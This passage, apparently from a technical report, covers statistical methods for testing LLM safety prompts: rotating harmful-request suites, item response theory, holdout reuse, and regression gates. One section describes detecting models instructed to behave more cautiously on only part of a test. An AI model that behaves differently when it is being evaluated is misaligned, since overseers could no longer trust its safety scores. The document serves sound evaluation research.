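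The comparison probably makes a fixed safety suite look better than it is, because Δ measures only a change in the source of the items. It leaves out a prompt's adaptation to the particular test items, which can make the score wrong even if the source never changes.

### Keeping scores comparable

Rotating the requests makes progress harder to track. If 94% of January's requests were refused under prompt A and 90% of April's under prompt B, prompt B may be less safe, or the April requests may be harder. The simplest remedy is to run prompt A on the April requests too. If only 85% of them are refused, prompt B is better on that set. This works only while the model that prompt A ran on is still available.

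Another remedy is to include some of the same requests, called anchor items, in both sets. If prompt B scores higher than prompt A on the anchors but lower on the rest, the new requests are probably harder. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024), a study of educational testing, treats the anchor score as a noisy measure of ability, which may not fully correct for differences. With 25 anchors and a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is 6 points, so there are too few anchors to explain a 4-point difference between January and April.

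A more serious problem is that the prompt can overfit to the anchors. Suppose an optimizer raises the refusal rate on the anchors from 90% to 98% without improving anything else. A developer who trusts the anchors would wrongly conclude that the fresh requests are unusually hard. Anchors must therefore stay out of the search and be kept as secret as the other held-out requests.

Anchors can also change in difficulty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) filters anchors before linking tests from different periods, and assumes only that they hold steady as a group, not that each one does. For safety prompts in several languages, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests a method for finding anchors whose relative difficulty is the same in every language.

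Developers can also link tests without repeating any requests. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same models answer every part of a benchmark, and their results link the parts. Safety developers could keep a panel of downloadable models with fixed prompts, including the original seed prompt, and run it on each new set of requests. If the panel's refusal rate falls by 5 points, the new set is about that much harder for those systems.

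### Item response theory

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this kind of linking more precise. It estimates how difficult each item is and how capable each test-taker is from the full pattern of answers. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability of a safe response is

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))].

Here θ is the system's level of safety, b is the request's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the request separates safer systems from less safe ones. With a = 1, a system at θ = 1 would refuse 73% of requests with difficulty 0 and 27% of requests with difficulty 2. Both scores imply the same θ, so once researchers know the difficulty of enough requests, they can give different requests in each round and still report results on one scale.

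In the study, published in August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the model to 5,067 items from the eight safety benchmarks and tested how well short tests could predict full scores for new models. For refusal strictness, a fixed set of 25 chosen items had a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the previous answers. With about ten items, adaptive tests estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

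Short tests make frequent checks easier, but an error of almost 5 points is too large to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 98%. A prompt optimizer could also easily overfit to a fixed set of 25 requests. Item response theory would be more useful for drawing different requests from a large private pool. The researchers did not test this kind of rotation in their main experiments, and they caution that their items may not remain informative for future models.

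Rotation adds little information if the new requests measure the same thing as the old ones. Estimated safety on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 across models, so replacing one with the other might barely change a ranking. However, optimizing a prompt on HarmBench could raise its score there more than on SORRY-Bench, which would make SORRY-Bench a useful check.

The method can also flag unusual patterns, such as a system that fails easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to detect models that they had told to behave more cautiously on only some of the test. The check caught 80% to 100% of these runs at a setting that falsely flagged 10% of normal models. An overfitted prompt might show a similar pattern, passing hard requests from the search and failing easier new ones, but this experiment did not involve optimized prompts.

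Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same approach to six safety benchmarks. On one with 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated values of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Using θ can help distinguish models when most scores are near the ceiling. Counting failures would reveal some of the same differences, since scores of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to 43 unsafe answers and one.

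The difficulty of new requests still needs to be calibrated. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a panel of reference models and a fixed set of anchors to define a difficulty scale, then places newly generated items on it. If a model is far safer or far less safe than the panel, the method generates items closer to that model's level. Calibration can conflict with secrecy, because running hidden requests on many commercial models means sending them to many companies. A panel of models on the developer's own computers avoids that risk, but it may be a poor guide to how difficult the requests are for stronger models.

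### Why old requests should stay

A request that has influenced the search can no longer help estimate how often the system refuses new requests, but it can still show that an old failure has returned. If a system once helped write a phishing email and a later prompt allows the same email again, the developer has found a real fault, even if the optimizer has seen the request hundreds of times. A pass is much weaker evidence, since the prompt may contain a rule for that exact wording.

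Such reversals happen in ordinary prompt optimization. In about 50 rounds of Wahi's contract and code reviews, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the earlier checks, including a language model's review, but lowered the pass rate when the program reran the tests. One edit reduced a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Developers can therefore use each request in two stages. A new request starts in the private pool, where it helps estimate how the system handles unfamiliar harms. After it leaks or influences a decision, it moves to the regression suite and a new one replaces it. The two sets need separate scores, because combining hundreds of passes on familiar requests with results from a small private pool would inflate the overall refusal rate.

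As the regression suite grows, the developer may need to remove duplicates to control costs. Item response theory is a poor guide to which requests to remove. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which every model gave the same result, because those items could not help compare models. A regression suite should still keep a request for nerve agent instructions that every system has always refused, because a single failure would matter.

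## How often can the same held-out requests be consulted?

A developer can use a held-out set once to get an ordinary estimate, but can reuse it only if each result reveals very little about the requests in it. For suites of 20 to 50 requests, the methods below guarantee almost nothing after repeated use. The evidence for these methods comes from mathematics and from experiments on tasks such as classification and school arithmetic. None of the experiments measured refusal of harmful requests.

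### Pass or fail is already feedback

A held-out set becomes a selection set as soon as its results influence the search. This is true even if the search receives only a pass or fail result for each prompt, because failures still determine which prompts it rewrites.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that an analyst can ask many questions fixed in advance, then combine the exact answers into one further question whose score on the data is far from its true value. If answers are given as exact averages, the data set may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions to stay accurate. Adding random noise to every answer reduces the required growth to roughly the square root of that number.

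Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but the risk of error can still grow with each one. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that k such answers can form at most 2^k different sequences. If an error has probability β for a question fixed in advance, its probability can therefore rise to up to 2^k × β for a question chosen after seeing those answers. Their method SparseValidate stops answering after a set number of positive results, which rules out most of the possible sequences.

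In the earlier example of 20 rounds on 50 requests, allowing for every possible history gave an upper bound of 28.6% on the failure rate of a prompt with a perfect score. If the program stopped at the second acceptance, the possible histories would include only 210 different candidates, and the bound would fall to 15.4%.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, from the same paper as SparseValidate, returns scores instead of yes or no. It needs an open set, which the analyst may study freely, and a hidden one. For a prompt optimizer, the open set could be the feedback set. Thresholdout handles each candidate as follows:

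1. It computes the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If they don't, it returns the open score, so the analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. If they do, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a budget of overfitting alarms.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

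With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. The required number of hidden items grows with the budget, but only logarithmically with the number of questions. The constants are so large that the theorem requires about 1.4 million items for 100 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one alarm.

Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in a test on artificial data. They labeled 20,000 examples at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, and held out half of them. A simulated analyst picked 500 of 10,000 attributes, using only those whose chance correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

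An error of that size would matter in a safety suite. If a model with an optimized prompt refuses 99% of the open requests and 96% of the hidden ones, it lets through 4% of the hidden requests, four times the open rate. With a 4-point threshold, Thresholdout would usually report a refusal rate of 99% for the hidden requests.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, in which participants submit many entries against the same hidden data. In terms of failure rates, it works like this:

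1. It scores the new entry on the hidden set.
2. If the failure rate is lower than the best one reported so far by more than a fixed step, it rounds the new rate to a multiple of the step and reports it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best.

A participant whose entry is slightly better therefore gets the same reply as one whose entry is much worse.

The theorem guarantees that the reported figure stays close to the true failure rate of the best entry so far, however the participants adapt. The worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items and grows very slowly with the number of entries. With 4,300 items and a step of 7 points, the theorem limits the error to 20 points after 100 entries, at 95% confidence. With 50 items, the limit is above 90 points whatever the step.

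In practice, the Ladder does much better than its worst case. Blum and Hardt attacked it and an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, keeping the guesses that scored well, and taking a majority vote. The vote scored far above chance on the ordinary leaderboard, although it was no better than chance on other labels. The Ladder showed only a small bias. It also ranked 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition almost the same way as the original leaderboard, so honest participants would have lost little.

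Those tests used a version of the Ladder that automatically sets its step to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the current best. Suppose a new prompt fixes four failures among 200 hidden requests and causes one. Its gain of 1.5 points exceeds the standard error of 1.1, so the Ladder reports the new score. If the prompt fixes only two and causes one, its gain of 0.5 points is below the standard error of 0.9, so the Ladder repeats the old score. Blum and Hardt describe this version's significance test as mainly a heuristic.

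Parallel searches need a larger hidden set if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Sending every candidate through one shared Ladder would avoid this increase, because the original guarantee covers any sequence of entries.

### REUSE

REUSE, the procedure from Sun and colleagues, addresses all three of the sources of false promotion described earlier. It tells the search only which candidate it accepted, if any. The search never learns a score or sees a hidden item. Each round has four steps:

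1. The search proposes K candidates, using separate development data and the earlier decisions.
2. For each candidate, REUSE counts wins, which are hidden items where the candidate succeeds and the current system fails, and losses, where the reverse happens. It ignores the rest.
3. It applies a sign test, which gives the probability of at least that many wins if each win or loss were a fair coin flip.
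4. A candidate passes if this probability is below the round's threshold. If several pass, REUSE accepts the one with the largest measured gain.

The threshold comes from an error budget α for the whole run. In round t, after a earlier acceptances, each comparison receives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (a + 1)(a + 2) × C(t − 1, a) × K^(a+1)].

C(t − 1, a) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had acceptances. K^a is the number of possible combinations of winning candidates in those rounds, and another factor of K covers the current candidates. The first two terms keep the total within α however long the search runs. REUSE allocates part of δ to the sign test and the rest to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

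If the hidden items are independent of everything that shaped the search, then with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the run is a real improvement. This guarantee no longer holds if anyone uses a failure on a hidden item to write a candidate prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an ordinary task, classifying forest types from map data. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the classifier in each of 200 rounds. They ran every method 30 times with 2,000 hidden items and 30 times with 10,000, and used 50,000 further items to check whether each accepted change had really helped. These are the results with 2,000:

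| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True final gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points | 0.47 |
| Separate 5% test of each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 |
| Error budget split equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 |
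| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 |

False acceptances made up 20.7% of all acceptances for the worst method and 0% for REUSE. Taking the best-scoring candidate still produced a final classifier as good as REUSE's, so most of that method's mistakes must have been small or later reversed. REUSE's advantage over that method was a more reliable log. REUSE probably did better than the equal split because its thresholds are more generous in early rounds, when large gains are easier to find. With 10,000 items, the equal split did almost as well as REUSE, at 6.90 points compared with 7.19.

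### What REUSE would require of a safety suite

Take a search with four candidates per round and a 5% error budget, half of it for the sign test. In round 10, after two acceptances, each comparison receives

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 64) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

Half of that is about 8 in a billion. A candidate with n wins and no losses passes if 2^(-n) is below this threshold, so it needs at least 27 wins. With one loss, it needs at least 31.

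| Stage of the search | Sign-test threshold | Wins needed with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, four candidates | 0.16% | 10 |
| Round 10, no earlier acceptances, four candidates | 0.0028% | 16 |
| Round 10, two earlier acceptances, four candidates | 0.0000008% | 27 |
| Round 10, two earlier acceptances, one candidate per round | 0.00005% | 21 |

The last row applies if the developer uses separate data in every round to choose the one candidate that REUSE will test.

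Suppose the current prompt fails on five requests in a 50-item suite. A new prompt can fix at most five, which is too few even in round 1, so REUSE would never accept a new prompt. If the current prompt fails on 10% of requests, a suite needs about 270 requests to contain 27 failures, and the new prompt would have to fix all of them. If the failure rate is 2% and the new prompt halves it without causing new failures, the suite needs about 2,700 requests.

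### Do stricter tests produce better prompts?

In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) proposes a less demanding test that can stop early. The program starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate for each item where the two prompts' results differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The program accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. If the candidate is no better than the current prompt, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

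That 5% applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average. It also holds only if the candidate does not depend on the test items. Shawn treats reuse as a question for experiments and makes no theoretical claim about it.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic, with 40 selection problems and five runs per condition. Shawn put a harmful instruction in the seed prompt, so removing it gave a large real gain. Keeping any change that scored higher meant accepting about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. PACE accepted only the real fix. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did just as well.

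In another condition, Shawn made the models' answers random and offered no large gain. The simple rule then accepted 13 to 21 useless changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under the simple rule.

Hu and Tang found no such advantage over complete searches. With 16 selection items, a rule that chose the best rewrite on half of them and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below simple acceptance, and a threshold calibrated on pilot data ended 2.1 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant. An ordinary 5% paired test did clearly worse on question classification, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

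The size of the available gains helps explain why the results differ. Shawn's planted fix was worth more than 50 points, which a strict test can detect on 40 items. On 16 items, the ordinary paired test requires at least five wins and no losses, a measured gain of 31 points, so it will reject most real improvements along with the false ones.

### Asking whether refusal has become worse

REUSE and PACE test whether a candidate is better. A safety gate usually checks whether refusal has become worse, perhaps because the developer changed the prompt to make it more useful. A prompt that refuses as well as its parent should pass that gate, but it would fail a test for improvement. Reversing the test to reject only proven regressions would be unsafe, because a small suite can rarely prove one.

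The developer could instead require evidence that the refusal rate has fallen by no more than, say, 1 percentage point. For one candidate fixed in advance, 299 hidden requests with no new failures would be enough at 95% confidence. At REUSE's threshold for round 10 in the example above, the developer would need 1,853 such requests. Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work, so these figures only illustrate how many requests might be needed.

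Losses can also add up when the margin applies to each edit separately. If the margin is 1 point, ten edits can each pass and together lose 10 points. Comparing each candidate with the original prompt, as well as with its parent, would limit the total loss.

*HarnessX* (2026) reports that regressions accumulated as its system edited an agent's harness, even though the system rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. On 103 multi-step research questions from the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached 73.8% in round 4 but fell to 49.5% by round 15, a drop too large to be ordinary noise.

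The gate could miss gradual losses because the agent had two attempts at each task and passed if either succeeded. If its chance of success on each attempt falls from 90% to 80%, it still passes 96% of the time, and at 50% it passes 75% of the time.

In a second case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to follow company rules in customer-service conversations about telecoms. The optimizer added reminders to the harness in five consecutive rounds. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder passed the gate, and compliance dropped to 80.7%. Compliance recovered after a later edit replaced all the reminders.

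Prompt optimizers that add one clause per failure could cause the same problem in a safety prompt. A developer would notice it sooner by running each harmful request several times and counting any unsafe answer as a failure. If a prompt refuses a request 90% of the time, one run has a 10% chance of exposing the weakness and five runs have a 41% chance.

*HarnessX* avoided the decline on GAIA by keeping several harnesses and sending each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks, reaching a final score of 87.4%. However, the evaluation used the same tasks as the search, so it doesn't show whether this works on new ones.

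### Checking the result after the search

The simplest way to preserve a held-out set is not to use it until the search has ended. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 items. After 19 rounds, they scored the seed prompt and the current prompt on these items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's nominal budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error in that gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

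An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many real gains. The audit is also too small to find rare failures reliably, because a prompt that fails on 2% of harmful requests has a 27% chance of a perfect score on 64 requests. A developer who dislikes the result and resumes the search will need new requests for the next audit, which is one reason to rotate the hidden requests.

Sometimes the developer also wants to use the audit items to choose among a few finalists. SIREN, a method from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separates the choice from the estimate by splitting the items repeatedly:

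1. The developer ends the search, fixes a shortlist of candidates, and takes a pool of items that the search never used.
2. SIREN randomly divides the pool in half. The scores on one half determine a weight for each candidate, with higher weights for better scores.
3. It uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. It repeats this with different splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
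5. It randomly reweights the items to calculate a confidence interval, which allows for uncertainty in both the choice and the final scores.

In tests of 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, the highest score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

Part of that difference comes from the choice of reference. In these experiments, SIREN would weight two candidates scoring 90% and 80% at about 52% and 48%, so its estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with this reference mix estimation error with differences between selection rules. A developer who will deploy only the top prompt needs an estimate for that prompt alone, based on items that weren't used to choose it.

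### The source of the requests

All these guarantees assume that the hidden items are independent samples from the source the developer cares about. A suite with many versions of the same request breaks that assumption, so 27 wins on versions of one phishing request would not satisfy REUSE.

Attackers can also break the assumption that future requests will come from the same source as the held-out ones, because they can use a style that the source doesn't contain. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study of false memories, an optimized prompt did well until the researchers strengthened the attack. Thresholdout, the Ladder or REUSE could at best have confirmed the earlier score, since all the held-out requests would have contained the weaker attack.
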